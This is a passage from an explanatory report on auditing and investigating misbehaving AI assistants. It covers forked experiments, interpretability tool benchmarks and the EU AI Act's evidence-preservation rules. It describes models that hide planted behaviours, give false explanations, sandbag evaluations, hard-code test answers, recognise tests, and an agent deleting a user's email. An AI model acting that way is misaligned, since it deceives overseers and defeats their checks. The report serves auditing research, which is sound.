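These measurements show that the reasoning became a poorer guide to what the model did. The pressure on the reasoning was probably the cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process. However, Google analysed existing runs rather than designing an experiment. The results also do not directly show that a developer who fixes what an outside evaluator finds will cause the same problem, because Google's training acted on the reasoning directly, whereas a developer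 might use a test result only to decide which examples to add.

Training on test transcripts could make a model's written reasoning less reliable in another way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Test transcripts are partly model-generated, but the finding concerns model-generated data in general, and OpenAI describes its measures as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

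### An experiment with forks

Suppose the regulator has sent its enquiries, and the assistant now recommends the fraudulent product in 20% of test conversations. This figure doesn't show whether the enquiries changed the assistant's behaviour. The team could have measured the rate beforehand, but that would also have been a test, and it might have changed the later results too.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by starting many forks from one snapshot of the whole assistant, including its memory and document store, and assigning them at random to three groups. The first group receives the earlier test, the second a neutral interaction of the same length, and the third nothing. Every fork then receives the same later test. The results in the table are invented.

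| First step | Later test: share recommending the fraudulent product |
|---|---|
| The regulator's enquiries | 20% |
| The same number of unrelated client enquiries, of similar length | 12% |
| Nothing | 10% |

The regulator's questions raised the rate by ten points. In the neutral group, an unrelated interaction of the same length raised it by two, so the other eight come from what the regulator asked. Without the neutral group, the evaluators couldn't tell whether to change the questions or ask fewer of them.

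The choice of neutral interaction affects the answer. In Temkit's control experiment, trivia shifted later judgements much less than balanced judgements did. If evaluators compare the regulator's enquiries with trivia, they measure the effect of discussing investments at all. Comparing them with ordinary investment enquiries that don't involve the suspect product measures a narrower effect. Evaluators should decide which effect to measure before they see any results.

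The forks also need to be alike. For each task, Liang and colleagues rebuilt the agent's environment twice and compared snapshots of its files, calendar, notes, reminders and email. Evaluators could check a sample of forks in the same way before testing. They should then run the groups side by side, because an assistant's answers can change with the load on the server, and groups tested at different times might differ for that reason alone.

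Comparing overall rates can miss a change. If the earlier test makes the assistant recommend the product to ten new clients and stop recommending it to ten others, the rate stays the same. Xu and colleagues built two memory programs that made identical choices in ordinary tests. When the researchers moved intact records to different positions in the history, one program changed 54% to 80% of its decisions, depending on the training run, and the other changed none.

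Evaluators should therefore also compare the answers question by question. A language model may answer the same question differently by chance, so *REPLAYLENS* corrects for this variation by asking each question twice under each condition. If two forks with the same history disagree on 10% of questions, and two with different histories disagree on 25%, the difference in history accounts for about 15 percentage points of the disagreement.

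### Solomon's four groups

Psychologists have faced a similar problem. To measure the effect of a lesson, researchers often tested pupils before and after it, but the first test might have taught the pupils something or changed how they responded to the lesson. In 1949 Richard Solomon proposed using four groups, all of which take the final test. Two groups have the lesson and two don't, and only one group in each pair takes the first test.

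Evaluators could use this design to study a repair to the financial assistant. In the next table, also invented, the regulator's enquiries replace the first test and the supplier's repair replaces the lesson. The table shows how often the forks recommend the fraudulent product at the end.

| | No repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier enquiries | 30% | 10% |
| Earlier enquiries | 32% | 20% |

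The repair lowers the rate by 20 points in forks that nobody has questioned, but by only 12 in forks that the regulator questioned first. Because the questioning reduced the measured effect by eight points, an engineer who tested the repair only on the assistant the regulator had used would underestimate the repair's effect.

The three-group experiment uses the two groups in Solomon's design that received no lesson, and adds the neutral group. It is enough if evaluators only want to know whether one test affects another. They need Solomon's design when something else happens between the two tests, such as a repair or an ablation. Evaluators can also start their forks from exactly the same state, whereas Solomon could make his groups alike only on average.

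### How many runs it takes

Small experiments will miss most carryover. To plan one, evaluators choose the smallest change they want to detect, and then decide how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (the power). The number of runs in each group is then approximately

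n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85 when calculated from the unrounded values.

For a rise from 10% to 20%, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the squared difference is 0.01. This gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 196 runs per group. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the result is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 683 runs per group, so halving the difference makes the experiment about three and a half times as large. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect, and a rise from 1% to 2% needs about 2,315 runs per group.

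These figures are for a single comparison. Evaluators who want to compare all three groups with one another have three chances of a false alarm. If they divide the 5% equally among the comparisons, they need about 262 runs per group to detect the rise from 10% to 20%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If evaluators put the regulator's enquiries to one fork and then copied that fork 196 times, every copy would have the same memory, including any accident in how the assistant wrote it. The results would mostly reflect that one history rather than the effect of the enquiries in general, so it is better to repeat the enquiries on many separate forks.

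If that requires too many resources, they can run the later test several times per fork. With m runs per fork, they multiply the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r measures how similar the results from one fork are, from 0 to 1. With ten runs per fork and r = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so 196 runs become about 284. Temkit applied the same correction to repeated use of the same test items, which reduced 8,387 observations to the equivalent of about 870 independent ones.

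For an assistant that uses tools, even the basic experiment takes time and money. In *STAGE-Claw*, one attempt at one task took 3 to 15 minutes and cost $0.17 to $6.55, depending on the model. At those rates, the later test alone, with three groups of 196 attempts, would take 29 to 147 hours if the attempts ran one after another, and would cost about $100 to $3,850.

A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that the earlier test was non-destructive. Suppose the system recommends the product in 10% of runs in each of two groups of 196. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so the earlier test could still have raised the rate by five points. Evaluators who want to call a test harmless should decide in advance how large a change they could tolerate, and run enough forks to rule out a larger one.

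A regulator without a snapshot can use the method of the Clinton–Gore poll. It opens new test accounts and asks each one two sets of questions, in one order for half the accounts and in the reverse order for the rest. This can reveal carryover within an account, but if the assistant also learns from all its users together, the accounts will affect one another. The experiment also adds its own questions to the live system.

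Outsiders can't fork a developer's next model, but they can keep some questions private and compare scores on these with scores on similar published ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim made a comparison like this by planting some benchmarks in the training data and leaving out related ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, contamination raised scores only on the planted benchmarks, so the comparison exposed it. After reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, contamination also raised scores on the related benchmarks, though by less, so part of the effect would look like a real gain in ability.

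## What do internal tests find that black-box tests miss?

Giving every test its own fork would stop the tests from affecting each other inside the assistant, but the investigators would still have to decide where to look first. The supplier's engineers could argue for starting inside the model, because an assistant that misleads clients might also mislead a regulator. That argument is hard to test on real incidents, because nobody knows the correct diagnosis in advance. Researchers have instead trained models to have a known hidden behaviour and counted how often investigators with different tools find it.

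### A benchmark of hidden behaviours

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. For example, some flatter every user, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 configurations. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the configurations it also had one extra tool. Each run ended with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any of them was right.

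The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models. The models rarely admitted to their behaviours, but some behaviours, such as flattery, were obvious from their ordinary answers.

The best tool was a black-box tool that raised the success rate to 58.0%. It gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat formatting. A second AI model wrote many different openings and returned all the continuations to the investigator. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, the technique did no better than chat. Two other black-box techniques with the same kind of assistance reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

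The five internal tools did less well, and their value depended on how the models had been trained. Three tools used passive reading (the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles), and two used steering. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations instead. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did three to four points worse with an internal tool than with chat alone.

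Sheshadri and colleagues describe two cases in which a tool made a large difference, and in both, internal tools found nothing that every black-box tool had missed. In the first, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with one of the models. It found the bias in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools. In the second, no internal tool helped the agent discover that a model praised only Anthropic's researchers. With an assisted black-box tool, it found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

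### Why evidence doesn't always help

The worst tool in the study steered models towards honesty. It lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator noticed how these replies differed from the normal ones and spent its time on false leads.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion. Distraction is one cause, and black-box evidence can distract too. When the agent could read summaries of conversations that an automated auditing program had held with the model, its own questioning of the model fell by about two-thirds. It found one behaviour, deferring to mistaken users, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37, down from 60.

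Agents also left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the unassisted version of text completion, the agent never tried it. Some agents had the right evidence but couldn't turn it into a hypothesis. For example, one model hard-coded the expected answers when it couldn't solve a programming problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding.

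Counting how often investigators cite internal evidence won't reveal this problem. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), AI-written audit reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence when internal evidence was available and 3.87 when it wasn't. They still cited 9.65 when the researchers shuffled the relevance information as a control.

A newer method, from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains an adapter that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour in words, which leaves less for the investigator to interpret. With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best internal tool in the same comparison. In November, *WaXup* (2026) reported a further improvement in training models to describe themselves, using smaller versions of the AuditBench models. Attaching the adapter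 changes the model's computation, so an evaluator should attach it to a fork and then question the fork.

AuditBench is a limited guide to real investigations. All its main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the internal tools. How much these tools help also varies with the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted clinical biases in models and gave an auditing agent internal tools on top of black-box access. All three internal methods helped the agent find racial bias, but steering reduced the agent's recovery of age bias by 0.21.

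### When a model gives false reasons

If a model would have explained its behaviour to anyone who asked well, an investigator who succeeds with an internal tool may owe that success to good questions rather than to the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Pando* to separate the tool's contribution from that of the questions.

Researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed its own hidden rule, which depended on one to four of the facts. A third of the models were taught to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were not taught to explain them, and a third were taught to cite a false rule based on other facts.

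Every investigator saw the same ten decisions by a model and predicted its decisions in 90 other cases. Some also received the output of one internal tool, computed on the same ten cases. Another received the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations learned | False explanations |
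|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Gradients measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would move the decision. Relevance patching is a more refined, related method. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder did no better than having no tool. Each figure has a margin of about two points either way, so relevance patching's lead is fairly secure.

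Asking the model for its reasons worked best when its answers were truthful. When the reasons were false, the investigator would have done slightly better without them. Relevance patching was nearly equally accurate in all three groups, which makes it the clearest example here of an internal test that finds information that the model's answers don't reveal.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the investigator already knows from the earlier decisions and the explanation. For the best possible predictor, the tool can raise accuracy by at most

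√(I / 2)

where I is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If a truthful explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues examined what made each tool's scores vary from one fact to another, and the results explain why the other tools failed. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores depended only on which fact was being scored, and about 2% depended on whether the model's rule used that fact. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read the facts, which the investigator already knew from the prompt.

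When investigators saw only three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching's lead over having no tool grew to about ten points for models with false explanations or no explanations. A method that needs few examples suits an examiner who has only saved client conversations to replay. But the experiment is much simpler than a real case. The models had about two billion parameters, the rules were short, and the investigators couldn't choose their own questions.

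### Behaviours that nobody planted

The internal tools in these studies had to find something that researchers had put there. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviours that had arisen on their own. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a program containing a function with two inputs, and their names, "max" and "min", misled it about the range of numbers the function could return. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

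Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such explanations, each backed by experiments of this kind. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions made by Opus, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

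Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the three tools helped in earlier studies of planted behaviours because narrow training leaves activations that don't fit the conversation, such as those for a secret word that appears nowhere in the text. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the investigator can already see it. The tools' output tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

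The three investigators of the financial assistant could use this distinction. If poisoned training examples caused the fraud, the model may contain something unusual that an internal tool could find. If a corrupted document caused it, removing the document from a fork and asking again would be a more direct test. Karvonen and colleagues studied only passive reading, because changing the prompt or the activations would have nearly run the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

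Intervening on a model's internals can help when a black-box result depends too much on wording. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested models for racial bias in judgements about court cases. The black-box test either changed a speaker's dialect or stated the speaker's race. The internal test steered the model with vectors from two datasets and gave more consistent results.

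Internal tests can also help detect evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if a model can recognise a test and behave well because of it, a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. It recommends using probes, as Heidari and colleagues did, to check for this ability. If a probe detected it, the regulator would know that the assistant's good answers might not be typical, but wouldn't know how the assistant behaves with real clients.

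### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging is particularly hard to detect by questioning, because a sandbagging model conceals what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside partners. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, deliberately performed below their ability on at least one evaluation, and the other three were benign. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

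In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts, and used linear probes for deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. The table shows how strongly it suspected each model at the end of each phase.

| Model | Truth | Suspicion without training | Suspicion with training |
|---|---|---|---|
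| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one of five models in the first phase and two of five in the second. It probably overstated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% suspicion of a sandbagging model and at most 50% of a benign one.

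Human investigators can also have useful internal evidence and fail to use it. At the end of the first phase, the blue team recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment, even though the team's probes had shown clearly raised deception scores for Cedar on many evaluations. The probes had also raised false alarms about other models, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. The blue team fine-tuned each model it tested on a single correct demonstration of a task, written by a stronger model, and then ran the evaluation again. This restored Cedar's full performance, and its scores rose sharply, with the largest gains on the evaluations where it had been holding back most. The team ran out of time before trying this on the one evaluation where Oak was sandbagging, and it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. After the game,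 the researchers found that one demonstration would also have restored Oak's full performance there, raising its score by about 35 percentage points.

A score can rise after this training even if the model wasn't sandbagging. Baobab, which was benign, gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Nearly every model became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The gain can also be larger than the ability a model was hiding. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so most of its improvement was probably new learning. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training more confidently for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

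In the game, the blue team used less invasive methods before more invasive ones on the same five models, much as the forensic rule would require. The game doesn't show whether that order helped. The better result in the second phase could have come from the training, the extra time, or what the team had learned earlier, and no other team worked in the reverse order. The early tests may even have done some harm, because the blue team strongly suspected Yew after the first phase, never had time to train it, and kept its wrong conclusion. One blue team and five models are too few to give reliable detection rates for any of these methods.

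### When other components compensate

Training Cedar was informative because the blue team knew how Cedar had scored before training. Ablation needs a baseline for the same reason, and also because the rest of the model may respond when part of it is removed.

The best-known example is a small task for GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, do most of the copying of the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads made up for most of the loss. An engineer who saw only the small change might conclude that the three heads hardly mattered.

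To find the backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the other heads twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. The made-up numbers below show why both measurements are needed.

| Head | Effect of removing it from the intact model | Effect once the main heads are gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always important | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 4 | 4 |
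| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Identifying the backup head requires comparing measurements from the intact and damaged models to see which head's measurement grew. Measurements from the intact model alone can't distinguish the backup from the irrelevant head, and those from the damaged model alone would put the first head at the top of the list, although its role hadn't changed.

In GPT-2, ranking the heads by growth identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.665, and the best using only the damaged model scored 0.767. Earlier researchers had identified these backups largely by how they changed after the main heads were removed, which may favour a method that makes the same comparison. But Gong and colleagues also held the heads they had found at their original outputs, and the damaged model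 then did much worse, which is good evidence that those heads were compensating.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They found one or two neurons in each of four larger models that carried just over half of the model's ability to judge statements true or false. They weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how other components responded. For 68 of 81 components, the response followed a straight line:

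E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, and λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is absent, and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the normal model, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the verdict. When an engineer removes the main signal, the component contributes 1. Its contribution rises because the ablation removed the signal it was already opposing, not because anything switched on.

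Fifty-two of the 68 components were counterweights of this kind. The line also explains why zero, mean and resampling ablation can give different answers, since each sets λ to a different value. To draw the line, an engineer needs a measurement of the unaltered model as well as an ablated one, because each supplies only one point.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both mechanisms. As the researchers removed ten heads from a model one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had suppressed the answer gradually stopped. The effect of removing the tenth head therefore depends on the nine already removed. Engineers who ablate several components in turn should restore the model between tests, unless they want to study the combined effect.

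### Side effects of steering

Steering a model to change one behaviour often changes others too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma models, using the unsteered models as baselines. It measured how clearly the intended concept appeared in the answers, as well as the models' fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more damage overall.

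The damage also depends on the language of the prompt. One simple method, which steers with the average difference between activations for two sets of examples, lowered the smaller Gemma model's fluency by 0.26 on a two-point scale for English prompts and by 0.58 for prompts in four other languages. Yang and colleagues compared each steered model with the unsteered one in the same language. Using an English baseline throughout would have mixed the effect of steering with the effect of changing the language.

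Some weak steering improved unrelated abilities, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gains. Evaluators therefore can't correct for side effects by assuming that steering always makes a model worse.

The damage can be large. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted answers, and little more than half as high for relevance to the topic. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore first established how strongly it could steer each behaviour without degrading the text, then measured how steering one behaviour changed the others.

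Suppose the engineers steer a fork of the assistant away from sales talk, and its rate of fraudulent recommendations falls from 30% to 5%. They may have found the cause, or the fork may now give such vague advice that it rarely recommends anything. To find out which, they need to compare the fork with the unaltered assistant on how often each recommends legitimate products and how well each answers ordinary questions.

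### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can also give the expected answer through activations that the model would not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose a model's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. If an engineer takes the first number from one and the second from the other, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each number is within its normal range.

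Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect the harmful kind. In four models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt and could respond only when an intervention pushed the model out of its usual state. Measuring how far the altered activation lay from normal ones often did worse than guessing at identifying the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. A better check forced later neurons back into the range they occupy when the unaltered model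 gives the same answer, then measured how much of the effect remained. This worked well when individual neurons had left their normal range, but less reliably when only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one method that searches for an effective intervention. Wrong routes may therefore be uncommon with simple interventions, but they are a serious concern when software searches for any change that produces the desired answer.

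Liu and Chen's check depends on knowing what each neuron normally does, so a baseline for an internal test should include the unaltered model's activations as well as its answers.

Engineers with a complete snapshot can measure a baseline on an unaltered fork at any time, so needing a baseline doesn't by itself mean that questioning has to come first. Only engineers who work on the live assistant have to measure it before they change it.

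### Has anyone tested the order?

No published study appears to have randomly assigned investigators to question a model first or look inside it first. In AuditBench, each extra tool had its own runs, and the agent could switch freely between the tool and chat. The investigators in *Pando* received all their evidence at once, and the sandbagging game had one fixed sequence.

The order of tests could affect the investigator even when it doesn't affect the model. Agents in AuditBench that read summaries asked fewer questions of their own. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave automated auditors different background material, including code and transcripts of earlier tests, and concluded that this context can affect what an auditor draws out of a model. An internal finding could usefully focus the investigator's later questions, or it could lead the investigator to ask only about that finding.

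Researchers could test this with the AuditBench models. They would have one group of agents use chat and then an internal tool, and another group use the internal tool first, with the same total budget for each group. Detecting a rise in success from 35% to 45% would take about 373 independent runs for each order. Sixteen runs on each of the 56 models would provide 896 runs, though researchers would have to account for the similarity between runs on the same model.

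## What does the law require before a system is altered?

Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act requires a company investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Lawmakers can protect evidence with a rule like this without knowing which order of tests finds the most faults. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had detailed rules for its own examinations of general-purpose models, but they don't set an order of tests.

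### The duty to inform

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The rule probably wouldn't cover the assistant that steered clients toward a fraudulent product, because investment advice isn't on the list. It could apply if the firm also used the assistant to score loan applicants and it started rejecting people from certain neighbourhoods, because credit scoring is on the list and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident. A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure can also be a serious incident.

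According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a system has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

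Paragraph 6 requires the provider to investigate "without delay", assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. The provider may not perform any investigation that involves "altering the AI system concerned" in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" until it has informed the authorities of that action.

Under the words "may affect", a provider that is unsure whether an experiment will affect a later evaluation still has to give notice. "Any subsequent evaluation" includes evaluations by other people, such as a regulator's experts. "Of such action" suggests that the provider has to describe the alteration it plans, and that the original incident report isn't enough.

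The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, and the article sets no waiting period. The authority has seven days from the incident report to take its own measures, but a provider could start ablating the model an hour after sending the notice. The notice gives the authority a chance to object or ask for a copy, but doesn't guarantee that the evidence will survive. ASTM's procedure for physical evidence also relies on notice.

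The wording leaves some doubt about when the restriction begins. Paragraph 6 opens with "Following the reporting of a serious incident", but a provider may have to investigate before it reports, to find out whether its system probably caused the harm. An engineer could destroy evidence during that work. The restriction includes the words "any investigation", so a careful provider would apply it from the start of its own investigation.

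The rule may also not cover the company that controls the model. If the firm put the assistant into service under its own name, the firm is the provider of the system, while the supplier provides only the underlying model. Paragraph 6, as worded, restricts the firm. The supplier could replace the model the next day in a routine update, and the firm's notice would not have preserved the old version. The firm would need a contract that lets it ask the supplier to keep it.

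### What counts as altering a system

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). However, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page written after the Act was amended in July 2026 (*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*).

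The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) goes further than the article. The article restricts investigations that alter the system, whereas the Commission proposes that providers give notice of any change that could harm the assessment. It asks them to consider:

- changes to components directly involved in the incident, including software updates and new settings
- changes that make data unavailable to investigators, such as overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools
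- changes that make it harder to reconstruct what happened, such as editing log files.

These factors cover much more than a deployed system's weights. The draft doesn't discuss assistants with memory or experiments on copies, but the table applies the draft's factors to the loan-scoring assistant.

| Action | What the investigator needs | Notice first? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying saved conversations on a copy and recording activations | White-box access | No |
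| Ablating or fine-tuning a fork | White-box access | Probably not, if the original and its records stay intact |
| Sending test applications to the live assistant, which saves them in memory | Black-box access | Probably yes |
| Restarting the live assistant, if this deletes old logs | Control of the server | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the live model to remove the bias | White-box access | Yes |

Whether the rule covers forks depends on the words "the AI system concerned". An experiment on a separate copy doesn't change the system that rejected the applicants, so the rule shouldn't apply. A cautious provider can still mention the experiment in its notice, which takes almost no effort.

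### A system that is still causing harm

If the firm discovers the fault while the assistant is still rejecting applicants, every hour it spends preserving evidence could mean more unfair rejections. But the firm must also take corrective action without delay, and because it only has to notify the authority first, it can send an email and act minutes later.

Neither the article nor the draft guidance contains an express exception for emergencies. If minutes matter, as when an agent is sending clients' money to a fraudster, the firm should stop the system and notify the authority immediately afterwards. The firm could reasonably argue that stopping a system is corrective action, not an investigation, so the article's restriction doesn't apply. The Commission's broader draft weakens this argument.

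Stopping a system usually destroys less evidence than patching it. The firm could send loan applications to human staff, or withdraw the assistant's permission to execute transactions, and leave everything else running. Either step would end the harm and leave the memory, prompts and document store unchanged. Killing the program is riskier, because it can erase open conversations and anything else held only in the computer's working memory. Summer Yue had little choice when OpenClaw was deleting her email, because it would have kept deleting while she copied its memory.

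The law doesn't list what to save first, but the order of volatility suggests an answer. Before stopping the assistant, the firm should save whatever the stop would erase, as long as this takes only a moment. That might include open conversations and logs that the program deletes when it restarts. After the stop and before any patch, the firm should take a snapshot of everything else it holds and ask the supplier to keep the exact version of the model. Saving the weights can wait until then because stopping the assistant doesn't change them, but it has to happen before a patch retrains or replaces the model.

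The firm then rarely needs to overwrite anything. It can store the faulty version and put a repaired copy into service in its place.

If saving the open conversations would take an hour and no partial measure would stop the harm, the firm should stop the assistant without saving them. Knowing the cause might protect future applicants, but the people the assistant rejects during that hour would certainly suffer, and much of the evidence on disk would survive the stop. The firm should write down what it lost and why, so that a later examiner doesn't mistake a missing record for evidence that nothing happened.

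### When the duty starts

It is unclear whether any provider has this duty yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to keep the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the same date. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states generally that obligations the Omnibus doesn't specifically address keep their dates.

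Latvijas Banka nevertheless dates the reporting duty from December 2027 and August 2028. Those dates will probably hold in practice, because one of the postponed sections contains Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk and that Article 73 therefore covers nothing. The Omnibus's preamble gives some support for this view, since it calls for the Commission to add several requirements, including those of Article 73, to the separate law on machinery by August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk rules.

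Even then, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. If the firm launched its loan-scoring assistant in 2026 and never redesigned it, Article 73 might never apply. A major repair after an incident could bring the assistant under the Act, but only after the firm had altered it.

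Financial firms may also have a narrower duty. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, Article 73 requires reports only about fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft applies this limit to financial firms that report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. If a lender's scoring system caused only financial losses, the lender might therefore report them under that Act instead, and paragraph 6 might not apply because it follows from a report under Article 73.

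Suppliers of general-purpose assistants can't avoid the high-risk rules just by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification would require them to exclude such uses clearly and consistently, including in their documentation and marketing.

### When the Commission tests a model

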